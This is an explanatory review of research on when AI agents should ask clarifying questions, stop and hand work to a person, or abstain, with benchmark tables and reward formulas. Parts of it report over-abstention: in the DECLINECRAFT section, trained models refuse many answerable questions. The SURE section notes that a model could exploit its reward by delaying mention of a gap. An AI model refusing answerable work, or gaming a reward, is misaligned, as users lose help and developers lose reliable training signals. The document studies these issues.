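In a guessing game, the task is to identify the target, so information gain is close to the right objective. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the criteria on ambiguous factual questions, where the model has to write a good answer. They built REIGN, a version of REVOIR that differs only in how it rates questions. REIGN rates a question by how much the reply should reduce uncertainty about the user's intention, while REVOIR rates it by how much the reply should improve the answer.

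The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B when its first answer was final. The researchers varied how many words each message could contain before the length penalty applied.

| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REIGN, smallest word allowance | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, smallest word allowance | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REIGN, best result | 5.3 | 0.540 |
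| REIGN, largest word allowance | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, largest word allowance | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Best of 20 sampled attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

With the largest allowance, REVOIR gave slightly better answers than REIGN and asked 3.5 fewer questions. REIGN kept asking as long as it predicted that another question would reveal more about the intention, even after its answers had stopped improving.

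That comparison reflects both which questions each system chose and when it stopped asking. The rows for the smallest allowance isolate the choice of question better, because both systems asked roughly two questions there. REVOIR scored 0.011 higher, which suggests that it chose somewhat more useful questions, but some of this small difference may be chance, since REVOIR's own score moved by almost as much between neighbouring allowances. The evidence that REVOIR asked fewer questions is clearer. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a method that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold came close to REVOIR in correctness, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

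REIGN did slightly better than REVOIR when the user could correct a wrong answer. Its best score with Llama was 0.577, compared with 0.569 for REVOIR. But the user had to answer a question or make a correction 6.9 times per conversation with REIGN and 3.6 times with REVOIR, so most users would probably prefer REVOIR.

Apart from the model that was shown the correct answer, heavy sampling scored highest in the table, above both criteria. At each turn, the model wrote 20 versions of its next message, a vote decided whether to ask or answer, and a judge picked the best message of the winning kind. This used about 73,900 tokens per conversation, compared with 21,500 for REVOIR with the largest allowance. Ten versions were enough to match REVOIR's score of 0.553, and that run asked 5.0 questions and used about 33,600 tokens. REVOIR's main advantage over heavy sampling on this task was therefore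 that it used less computation.

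## When to ask during a long task

An agent on a long task can ask the user before it starts, partway through or not at all. Until it gets a reply, it works on an assumption, and a wrong assumption can spoil everything it does in the meantime. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realizes that the user meant fiscal quarters.

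An agent can't ask every question at the start of a long task, because some gaps appear only once the work is under way. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that an agent meets more unknowns the more work it does. The agent may also find some of the missing facts without help.

Suppose the agent has to open the finance folder whichever quarter the user wants, and there is a 40% chance that the files there will settle the matter. If a question places a burden of 1 point on the user, opening the folder before asking lowers the average burden to 0.6. If the files don't settle the matter, the agent should ask before building the table, because it gains nothing by waiting longer and a 30% chance of picking the wrong quarter would waste an average of 9 of the 30 actions. More generally, an agent should usually ask just before the first action that depends on the answer,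 or sooner if the user is slow to reply.

### Supplying the missing fact at different times

Gulati and colleagues propose a bound on the value of a late answer. Let C(t) be the agent's commitment at time t, meaning the share of its actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Then

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

If 40% of the actions depend on the fact, a reply is worth at most 60% of what it would have been at the start. The researchers expected commitment to a goal to build up quickly, since the goal shapes nearly every action, and commitment to an input, such as which file to use, to build up gradually.

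The formula works better as a hypothesis than as a strict limit. Read literally, it makes a reply worthless once the agent has taken a single action that depends on the goal, because that action is 100% of its work so far. It also assumes that the agent can't undo anything, but most agents can rebuild a table with some extra work.

To test the idea, the researchers took 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW. These included 36 tool-use tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, 30 office tasks from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a business, and 18 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. They ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three benchmarks and DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. Newer models have since replaced all four.

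The agents couldn't ask questions in this experiment. Instead, the researchers sent the missing fact as a user message, such as a request for the result in CSV format. They sent it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions the same model took when given the complete request. In other runs, the agent had the complete request from the start or never received the fact. Each model made three attempts per condition, for more than 6,000 runs in total.

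The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. A case is one task tried by one model.

| Missing fact | Cases | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
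| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal at the 10% mark raised success from 0.40 to 0.78, almost as high as with the complete request. Most of that gain was lost when the goal was supplied at the 30% mark, and all of it was lost at 70%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark usually comes after the first action, and in a ten-action task the 30% mark comes after the third. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but the models defaulted to JSON. By the halfway point, two of three models had to discard three to five actions to switch to CSV.

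Clarifications that supplied missing inputs lost their value more slowly, probably because agents can find many of these inputs by exploring. An agent told only to query "the customer database" can list the tables and find the one that holds the customers. Gulati and colleagues conclude that these clarifications stay useful until about halfway through a task. The evidence is thin on MCP-Atlas, where the advantage at halfway was 0.36 against 0.33, a difference of about one case. It is clearer on SWE-Bench Pro.

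According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the paper's detailed results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying a missing constraint at the 90% mark raised the score from 0.56 to 0.68. Across all 11 combinations of benchmark and missing fact, an answer at the 90% mark did better than no answer in six, the same in three and worse in two. The larger of the two losses, for missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, amounts to about two cases. Late answers mostly did no harm, but they helped less than early ones.

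Some of the answers counted as late on SWE-Bench Pro came at the first action. A few of its tasks take a model only one action when the request is complete, so all five insertion points fall on that action. This would make the benefit appear to last longer than it does.

The samples are also small. On MCP-Atlas, the steep fall for goals is from 14 successes in 18 cases to 9, and those cases come from a small number of tasks that several models attempted. On SWE-Bench Pro, the case counts for the four kinds of missing fact add up to 88, although 18 tasks and three models allow only 54. Some tasks must therefore count under more than one kind, which makes the kinds harder to compare. When the researchers split the tasks by how serious the gap was, they found a statistically significant benefit only for critical goals and constraints, and only up to the 30% mark.

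On TheAgentCompany, agents solved at most 29% of cases even with the complete request, and timing made little difference. The models agreed closely on which of these cases they solved, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87. Gulati and colleagues take this as evidence that the effects of timing depend on the task rather than the model. But the models would also agree if they found the same tasks hard.

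In nine of the 11 combinations, the 10% mark gave the best result or tied for best. But the experiment supplied answers without requiring the agent to work out what was missing or a person to stop and reply. It therefore couldn't measure the main benefit of waiting, which is that the agent may no longer need to ask, so these results don't mean that an agent should always ask at once.

Waiting led to more wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that didn't appear in runs with the complete request rose from zero at the 10% mark to 21.7% at the 90% mark. The first few actions there, such as opening a browser, were useful whatever the user wanted. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since some of the extra actions were exploration that helped the agent later.

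### When agents chose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also let agents decide whether and when to ask. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each ran 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, with a tool for asking the user. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the agent to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude in 23% and Gemini in none. In sessions with a question, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, and Claude 50%.

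Judging by the MCP-Atlas results, that is late to ask about a missing goal. However, the percentages are based on each session's actual length, so an agent that asked early and gave up soon after would appear to have asked late. On these office tasks, supplying a missing goal early made no measurable difference, so the sessions don't show how much the delay mattered.

The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is odd because every task was missing information and the model asked in only half the sessions. An agent could complete some of the tasks without that information, but GPT-5.2 may well have asked too rarely.

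Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%. The researchers hypothesize that Claude may have asked better questions. But they also report that GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as whether to use the fiscal or calendar first quarter, while Claude's were broader, which is evidence against this. The two models differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

### Asking for help when the work is blocked

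An agent may need a person's help even when the request is clear. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark called ImpasseBench from 102 software repairs that an agent can normally complete. They added one of twelve faults to the agent's environment. Six of these are lasting barriers that only someone else can remove, such as a source folder that the agent has no permission to change. Others clear after a retry or two, or still let the agent finish part of the work.

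A good agent shouldn't call for help at the first error. If it can't edit a file, it may be able to change the permissions. So for each lasting fault, the researchers defined what evidence an agent needs before it stops. For the locked folder, it needs a refused edit and then either a check of who owns the folder or a failed attempt to change the permissions.

Eight models worked on these tasks with a limit of 80 steps. When they faced a lasting barrier, they gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They could then have ended the run and declared the result unverified, but many carried on, and about a third of runs used all 80 steps.

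Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and told them to use it for persistent faults. The table compares runs with and without the tool.

| Behaviour at a lasting barrier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Stopped within ten steps of enough evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Ran out of steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |

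Agents took as long as before to gather the evidence, so the improvement came from acting on it sooner. The experiment introduced the tool and the instructions together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

The benefit varied widely between models. The share of runs that hit the limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two GPT-5.6 models never hit the limit in either condition. Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only 20% of runs. A simple monitor written for this model looks for telltale combinations of errors and reminds the agent to review what it can still do. On 102 new tasks, the monitor raised handoffs from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the fault after each accepted handoff, and the share of completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Results on tasks without a fault hardly changed.

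The tool also caused a few agents to stop too soon. In ten runs, the agent handed over an empty repair even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra.

A timely handoff doesn't help much if the person can't tell what the agent has already done. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 74% of the handoff reports good enough for someone to act on. Nearly all the reports explained the fault and the help needed, but 36% left out some of the agent's progress, such as which edits it had made and whether it had tested them.

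### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic studied Claude Code in real work and recorded why the agent stopped. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to Anthropic. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026) reports that Claude stopped to ask on 16.4% of turns in these tasks and users interrupted on 7.1%.

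More questions on harder tasks are a good sign, since harder tasks usually contain more unknowns. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The published figures don't show how far into a turn the questions came or whether the answers improved the work. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so many questions probably reached a user who was still at the keyboard and had lost very little time. Timing matters most in turns longer than 45 minutes, which made up only about one in a thousand at the beginning of 2026.

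Users also supplied facts without being asked, giving missing technical context or correcting the agent in 32% of interruptions. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, even though they were more likely to let it act without approval. They seem to have let the agent start and stepped in when it went wrong, which works only while someone is watching.

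### What developers tell agents

Anthropic's guidance on when to ask depends mostly on whether the agent can undo an action. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suggests telling the model to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change in scope, or input that only the user can provide. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers developers two opposite prompts. One tells the model to infer what the user probably wants, look up missing details with its tools, and proceed. The other tells it to stick to research and recommendations until the user clearly requests a change.

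Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes missing information that an agent can find by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. In its less clear-cut example, a company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a limit, and Claude asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. If Claude already has access to the drive, reading the policy is quick and harmless, so under the Fable 5 instruction Claude should probably read it without asking.

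Some instructions discourage questions much more strongly. jc-aiwiki's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers of fully automated systems to tell the model that the user isn't watching and that it should go ahead with reversible actions. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco reports finding a similar paragraph in Claude Code's program file. It was active on his computer even though he was watching and could have answered. He countered it with an instruction telling the agent to refer every unclear decision to him.

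Whether a step can be reversed doesn't account for the time lost if it's wrong. If an agent spends an hour building a table for the wrong quarter, the table can be replaced, but the user has lost an hour. An agent told to proceed with anything reversible could guess the quarter, whereas an instruction to ask the user for "input that only they can provide" would have it ask first.

Advice for chatbots can also be wrong for agents. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *System prompts* for chat told Claude to try to address an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per response. Those instructions suit short answers, but on a long task an attempt may take an hour, and several questions in one message may be less trouble for the user than several interruptions.

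### What an interruption costs

Gulati and colleagues cite earlier research on people at work that found the timing of an interruption affects how well they do their task, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. An agent usually can't tell whether the user is busy, but it can avoid scattering small questions through the day.

A question can also leave the agent idle. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* notes that some runs last for hours and suggests that developers check on them from time to time instead of waiting. If the agent asks a question five minutes after the user leaves for the evening, it may do nothing until morning.

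In 2026, Claude Code's developers changed it to continue working when users didn't answer its questions. Thariq, the engineer responsible, explained in an online discussion that questions had been blocking long jobs. One user there described leaving a project to run for hours and finding that Claude had stopped early on to ask something. Others objected to the change, and Thariq acknowledged that some people relied on the questions as a safety check. By then, Anthropic had turned automatic continuation off by default. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) dates the change in default to July 3 and lists waiting times of 60 seconds, 5 minutes and 10 minutes for users who still want automatic continuation.

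How long an agent waits for a reply should depend on the question. It can safely choose a chart colour itself after a minute, but it should wait as long as necessary for an answer about whether to delete a database. An agent could state with each question what it will do if nobody replies, and continue without a reply only when the user could easily reverse the result.

### Alternatives to stopping

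Asking several questions together reduces the number of interruptions. Suppose the burden on the user is 0.8 points for each interruption, however many questions it contains, plus 0.2 for each question. Three separate questions total 3 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 3 points, while one message with all three totals 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. The combined message still has the lower total if one question turns out to be unnecessary, since asking the other two separately would total 2 points. If only one question was needed, asking it alone would have been better, at 1 point.

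An agent can only combine questions about gaps it has noticed. Claude Code's Plan Mode partly addresses this by showing the user the whole plan before any work begins. The user may spot wrong assumptions that the agent missed, and can correct several at once. The agent will still need to ask later about gaps that appear only during the work.

Stating an assumption lets the agent continue without a reply, though it didn't make up for the missing detail in the research reports that Wen and colleagues tested. On a long task, the agent can state an assumption when it makes it, rather than in the final report, so that a user following the work can correct it early. The agent can also make the correction easier. If the report agent enters the quarter's start and end dates in one place, and every calculation refers to them, switching to the other quarter means changing two dates and rerunning the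 calculations.

The agent can also ask its question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. Suppose the quarterly report takes 60 minutes, including 20 minutes of work that is the same for either quarter, and the user takes 45 minutes to reply. The table shows when the agent would finish.

| What the agent does while waiting | Finishing time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 minutes |
| The 20 minutes of unaffected work | 85 minutes |
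| The unaffected work, then the likelier quarter | 60 minutes if the guess is right, 85 if it is wrong |

If the guess has a 70% chance of being right, the last option takes 67.5 minutes on average. It never takes longer than the option above it, because the agent would otherwise have been idle. A wrong guess wastes 25 minutes of computation but none of the user's time, as long as the agent keeps the provisional work separate and can discard it. The agent could draft the email to investors while it waits, but it shouldn't send it.

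*Don't Wait to Reply* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea in conversation. While the user is typing, the model guesses several likely replies and starts reasoning about each one. When the real reply arrives, the model picks the closest guess and reuses the reasoning that still fits. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B in simulated medical interviews, this cut the average delay from 2.56 seconds to 1.43 and left accuracy about the same. On tasks where the model had to find out what a user wanted, the delay fell less, from 3.04 seconds to 2.32, because those replies are harder to predict. The researchers calculated these delays from token counts and assumed typing speeds. An agent waiting 45 minutes for a reply would have time to prepare for many more possibilities, though much of that computation would be wasted.

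## Training a model to ask while it reasons

Prompts and monitors can get a model to ask more useful questions, but they leave its weights unchanged. Ordinary reasoning training rewards only answers, and most of the evidence suggests it makes models abstain less. Since 2024, researchers have tried to train models to ask. Their methods differ mainly in what they reward, from copying a good example to ending the reasoning soon after the model notices that information is missing.

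### Copying good examples

The simplest method is to train the model to reproduce good responses. Huang and colleagues did this with training problems from CRITIC-math, their dataset of problems with a missing premise or goal. They told DeepSeek-R1 to ask for any information it needed, then collected its responses. They kept its response to a complete problem only if the answer was correct, and its response to an incomplete one only if it asked a question. This gave about 10,800 examples, roughly half of them for incomplete problems.

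One copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model learned only from DeepSeek-R1's final replies, and another learned from its reasoning traces as well. The table compares both with Alibaba's own reasoning version of the model on problems based on a standard competition set. All three had an instruction saying they could ask.

| Model | Asked when a premise was missing | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked about complete problems | Solved complete problems |
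|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on replies only | 78.4% | 94.9% | 4.1% | 73.4% |
| Trained on traces and replies | 57.4% | 62.8% | 1.2% | 80.8% |
| Alibaba's reasoning version | 51.6% | 50.4% | 0% | 97.5% |

Adding the traces raised the share of complete problems the model solved by 7 percentage points, but the model asked for a missing premise 21 points less often. Huang and colleagues call this a dilemma between deep thinking and asking. Needless questions fell by only 3 points, so a general reluctance to ask explains little of the 21-point drop.

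In the CRITIC-math data, every response to an incomplete problem ended with a question, yet the model that also learned from the reasoning traces asked less than the one that didn't. Copying bad replies can't explain this result, though it might explain why training on 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses made a small model abstain less in the earlier experiment. The traces may have reduced asking because they are much longer than the replies, so most of the training went into predicting the reasoning and relatively little into the decision to ask.

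Training on the traces also didn't stop the model from noticing a gap and answering anyway. In about 22% of the cases where it failed to ask for a missing premise, the model had recognized in its trace that it needed to ask, about the same rate as DeepSeek-R1.

### Rewarding what happens later

If a developer scores each reply by itself, a clarifying question can look like a poor reply. When a user asks for a quarterly report, "Calendar or fiscal quarter?" contains no report, while a confident report on the wrong quarter may look excellent to a judge who doesn't know which one the user wanted. The question's value is visible only after the user answers and the model writes the right report.

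*STaR-GATE* (2024) was an early attempt to account for this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) explain in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that it trains a model on its own conversations, keeping only those with good outcomes. They point out that this filter doesn't show which question helped. If a successful conversation contains one useful question and two useless ones, the model learns to ask all three.

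*CollabLLM* (2025) rewards a reply for its effects on simulated future turns, according to Khebour and Krishnaswamy's *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026). A question about the quarter can earn a high score if the simulated conversation then produces the right report.

### Asking in the middle of the trace

In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to interrupt its reasoning with a question and continue once it had the reply. They started with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it in two phases.

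The first phase taught the model the format. DeepSeek-R1 wrote traces for open-ended questions, and the researchers split each trace into sentences. They measured the uncertainty of a sentence with m tokens as

U = −(1/m) Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token. A sentence whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would score 0.80, while one with 0.9 for every token would score 0.11. At the most uncertain sentences, GPT-4o-mini inserted a question and an invented reply from the user. The model then learned to reproduce the edited traces.

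This is a rough way to place questions, because a sentence can score high when the model is unsure how to word it or when a calculation is difficult, and asking the user would help with neither. The first phase also made the model worse at its tasks. Its accuracy on mathematics conversations fell from 15.2% to 9.7% when a simulated user answered its questions.

The second phase, which the researchers call user-intent alignment, used reinforcement learning to teach the model which questions were worth asking. Llama 3.1 8B played the user and knew what the user wanted. If the model's final answer was wrong, it earned nothing. If the answer was correct, the reward was

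R = S × (1 + E × H)

S is a fixed base score, and H is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how helpful the questions were. E measures efficiency and equals (N − n) / (N − 1), where n is the number of questions and N is the maximum allowed. If the model asked nothing, the second term is zero and the reward is S.

The next table gives the main results. Document editing has a BLEU score, which measures how closely the text overlaps with a reference version.

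| Model | Mathematics solved | Programs passed | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, told to ask | 22.9% | 19.7% | 7.1 |
| STaR-GATE | 1.8% | 8.8% | 7.0 |
| CollabLLM | 16.2% | 10.2% | 28.0 |
| Reasoning model before training | 15.2% | 9.1% | 34.9 |
| After both phases, answering its own questions | 20.8% | 10.9% | 41.1 |
| After both phases, with a simulated user | 32.7% | 22.9% | 41.4 |

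The last two rows help separate the effect of new information from other benefits of training. On mathematics, the model improved by 5.6 points when it had to invent the user's replies, and by another 11.9 when it received replies from the simulated user. On document editing, the simulated user's replies made almost no difference, so most of the gain there must have come from other changes in how the model worked.

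Training also cut the average length of a mathematics conversation from about 3,600 tokens to 1,700, with 1.8 turns per problem. The comparison with STaR-GATE and CollabLLM is less clear because Chen and colleagues scored the methods differently. For document editing, they averaged the older methods' scores over the whole conversation, including early drafts, but scored only the final output of their own model. For mathematics, the scoring rule favoured the older methods because a conversation ended as soon as it produced a correct answer.

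Both parts of the question bonus, efficiency and helpfulness, mattered. Without the bonus, accuracy on mathematics fell to 27.5%. With only the efficiency part, it fell to 25.1%, because the model answered too soon. With only the helpfulness part, the average conversation took 2.6 turns, which suggests that the model asked too many questions.

The full reward can also encourage needless questions. If S is 1 and N is 5, a correct answer earns 1 without a question and 1.8 after one question with a helpfulness rating of 0.8. After three questions with the same rating, it still earns 1.4. In this formula, only a low helpfulness rating prevents the model from gaining by asking, although Chen and colleagues say that the reward favours direct answers to clear requests.

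A later test suggests that the model did ask too readily. On questions about short passages, it asked for clarification on about 49% of the ambiguous questions and 29% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues report that 22% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. At that rate, the trained model would ask about 109 useful questions and 230 needless ones for every 1,000 requests, while GPT-4o would ask about 34 of each.

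### Scoring the question itself

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh et al., 2025) trains an agent to book restaurants, hotels and trains in conversation with a simulated user. It rewards the agent for its questions, regardless of the outcome of the task. Half of the reward is for format, with full credit when the agent reasons and then asks a question. The other half is a judge's rating of the question, based on criteria such as whether it is clear and addresses the missing information.

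The trained agent, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, completed 46.2% of its tasks, up from 25.6% before training. The average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, evidently because asking a good question early saved the user from sending several later messages.

Reinforcement learning may not have been necessary for this gain. Preference training on pairs of conversations about the same goal, where one succeeded with a clarifying question and the other failed without it, reached 45.7%. Its difference from the reinforcement learning result was well within the variation between runs. Training the model to copy only the successful conversations reached 28.8%, so the contrast with failures seems to have mattered most.

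SpeakRL doesn't directly teach a model to balance asking and acting, because its reward has no penalty for needless questions. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to long or repetitive questioning. The tests drew on the same part of the booking dataset as the training conversations, so the model may do worse on new kinds of task.

### Rewarding when to ask, what to ask and the answer

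Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, combines three rewards. The first is the quality of the final answer, measured by its overlap with the correct one. The second measures how much each reply from the user helped:

G = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model computes both probabilities, and the training program multiplies G by 0.3 to get the reward for the question. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, G is log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward is about 0.42. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the reward is 0.

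In one example, a simulated user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for more context, and when the user only repeated the request, it gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

The third reward depends on whether a question was necessary. The dataset labels each request as ambiguous or clear.

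| Request | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If s is the probability that a request is ambiguous, the average value of this reward is 0.3s − 0.3(1 − s) for asking and −0.3s for answering. On this reward alone, asking is therefore better when s is above one third. The other two rewards can lower this threshold, because a useful question also improves the answer.

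Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables and text. They then removed the second reward, the third, or both.

| Rewards besides the final answer | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Only the effect of each reply | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Only whether a question was necessary | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
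| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Before reinforcement learning, a model trained only to imitate example conversations never asked the user a question. In reinforcement learning, the reward for necessity did the most to make the model ask, and the reward for useful replies improved the answers that followed.

Freezing the model that calculates G was also important. When Li and colleagues had the model in training score its own questions instead, the answer score fell to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. They explain that G then changes whenever the model changes, so it is no longer a steady measure of whether a question helped. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

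Even when trained with all three rewards, the model would ask mostly needless questions in ordinary use. About 16% of the requests in the dataset are ambiguous. At that rate, out of every 1,000 requests, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous requests and 218 clear ones. On two sets of ordinary factual questions it had not seen in training, it asked for clarification much less often, about 6% and 9% of the time.

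### Rewarding a trace that stops at the gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward for models that notice a gap early but keep reasoning. They call it SURE, short for sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency. Let n be the number of sentences in the trace and k the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. The reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k) / n

where a is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Abstaining counts as correct if the question is unanswerable. Another language model reads each sentence separately to find k.

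Suppose a model first identifies the gap at sentence 10 of a 40-sentence trace and correctly abstains at the end. The remaining 30 sentences make up three quarters of the trace, so the reward is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If the trace stops at sentence 12 instead, the reward rises to about 0.917. If the model gave an unjustified answer, the reward would be 0.125 for the longer trace and about 0.417 for the shorter one. A correct response always earns more than 0.5 and a wrong one earns at most 0.5, so the model can't raise its reward by giving up accuracy for a shorter trace.

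A model could exploit the formula by delaying any mention of the gap until sentence 38 of 40, which would still score 0.975. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that training mainly shortened the traces. After training, the models with about 4 billion parameters mentioned the gap at about the same point as before, and the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned it earlier.

They compared SURE with a reward for correctness alone and with one that also subtracted a penalty for every token beyond a set length. The table gives averages over the four models.

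| Reward | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Tokens on answerable questions | Change in answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −0.03 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −0.09 |

Abstention recall rose by 0.175 on average. It is unclear whether this figure covers SURE alone or all three rewards, and the paper's abstract gives a gain of 14.7% for SURE. All three rewards improved abstention, so much of the gain probably came from the reward for correctness. SURE's advantage was that it roughly halved the length of traces on unanswerable questions while harming accuracy less than the length penalty did.

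The models trained with SURE also still reasoned longer when a prompt stressed that the task was important. For the 4-billion-parameter models, this prompt added 354 tokens on unanswerable questions after training with SURE, compared with 103 after training with the length penalty.

SURE trains a model to abstain, and it rewards "I don't know" as much as a precise question about the missing fact. To teach a model to ask, a developer would need to add a reward for the question, such as CIGAsk's measure of how much the reply helped. The models in these experiments were all small and were told in the prompt that information might be missing, so the gains may not carry over to a large model with an ordinary prompt.

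### When reinforcement learning adds little

Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared imitation with reinforcement learning in a task where they could calculate the best number of questions to ask. A shopper asks about an item such as a jacket, and the assistant has a list of items the shopper might mean. The assistant can choose an item or ask about one attribute at a time, such as brand or price. A correct choice scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

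The imitation data came from an oracle that had access to the right item and repeatedly picked the question that best narrowed the list. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to copy the oracle's decisions, then continued training it in several ways, with five runs for each.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with no instructions about the task | 0.486 |
| Always answers at once | 0.584 |
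| Imitates the oracle | 0.938 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.926 |
| Imitation, then ArCHer | 0.918 |
| Imitation, then BACE | 0.940 |

DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning models, and ArCHer adds a second component that estimates the value of each message. Neither method improved on imitation. In one GRPO run, the model gradually stopped asking a second question. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or more, and its average reward was 0.881.

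The reward structure helps explain how this could happen. When two equally likely items remain, answering earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then answering earns 0.9. But only 9% of the test conversations needed a second question, so skipping it lowers the average across all conversations by much less than 0.9. GRPO also gives every message in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation become more likely or less likely together.

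BACE, the researchers' own method, keeps the imitation model fixed. At each turn, that model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and reinforcement learning trains only a small component that chooses between them. In all five runs, the component learned almost the same rule, which was to keep asking while more than one item remained possible.

BACE had little room to improve on the oracle, whose strategy was already close to the best possible. When it started from a weaker imitation model, BACE raised the reward from 0.908 to 0.945. Reinforcement learning may therefore be more useful when good examples are scarce. Most real tasks have no oracle, and a vague request doesn't come with a list of everything the user might mean.

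### Models that abstain too much

Training can also make a model too cautious. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search wiki pages from before April 2025, which contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features that the wiki first described later, such as copper horse armour.

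Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain when it lacks support for an answer, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The search failed to return the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions, which justified some of the refusals, but most were needless.

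The other two abstention-trained models they tested, one of them larger, showed the same pattern. All three were close to the best trade-off other models had already achieved between abstaining when they should and attempting answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training moved the models along this trade-off without improving it. A developer who measured only correct abstentions would have mistaken the change for a large gain.

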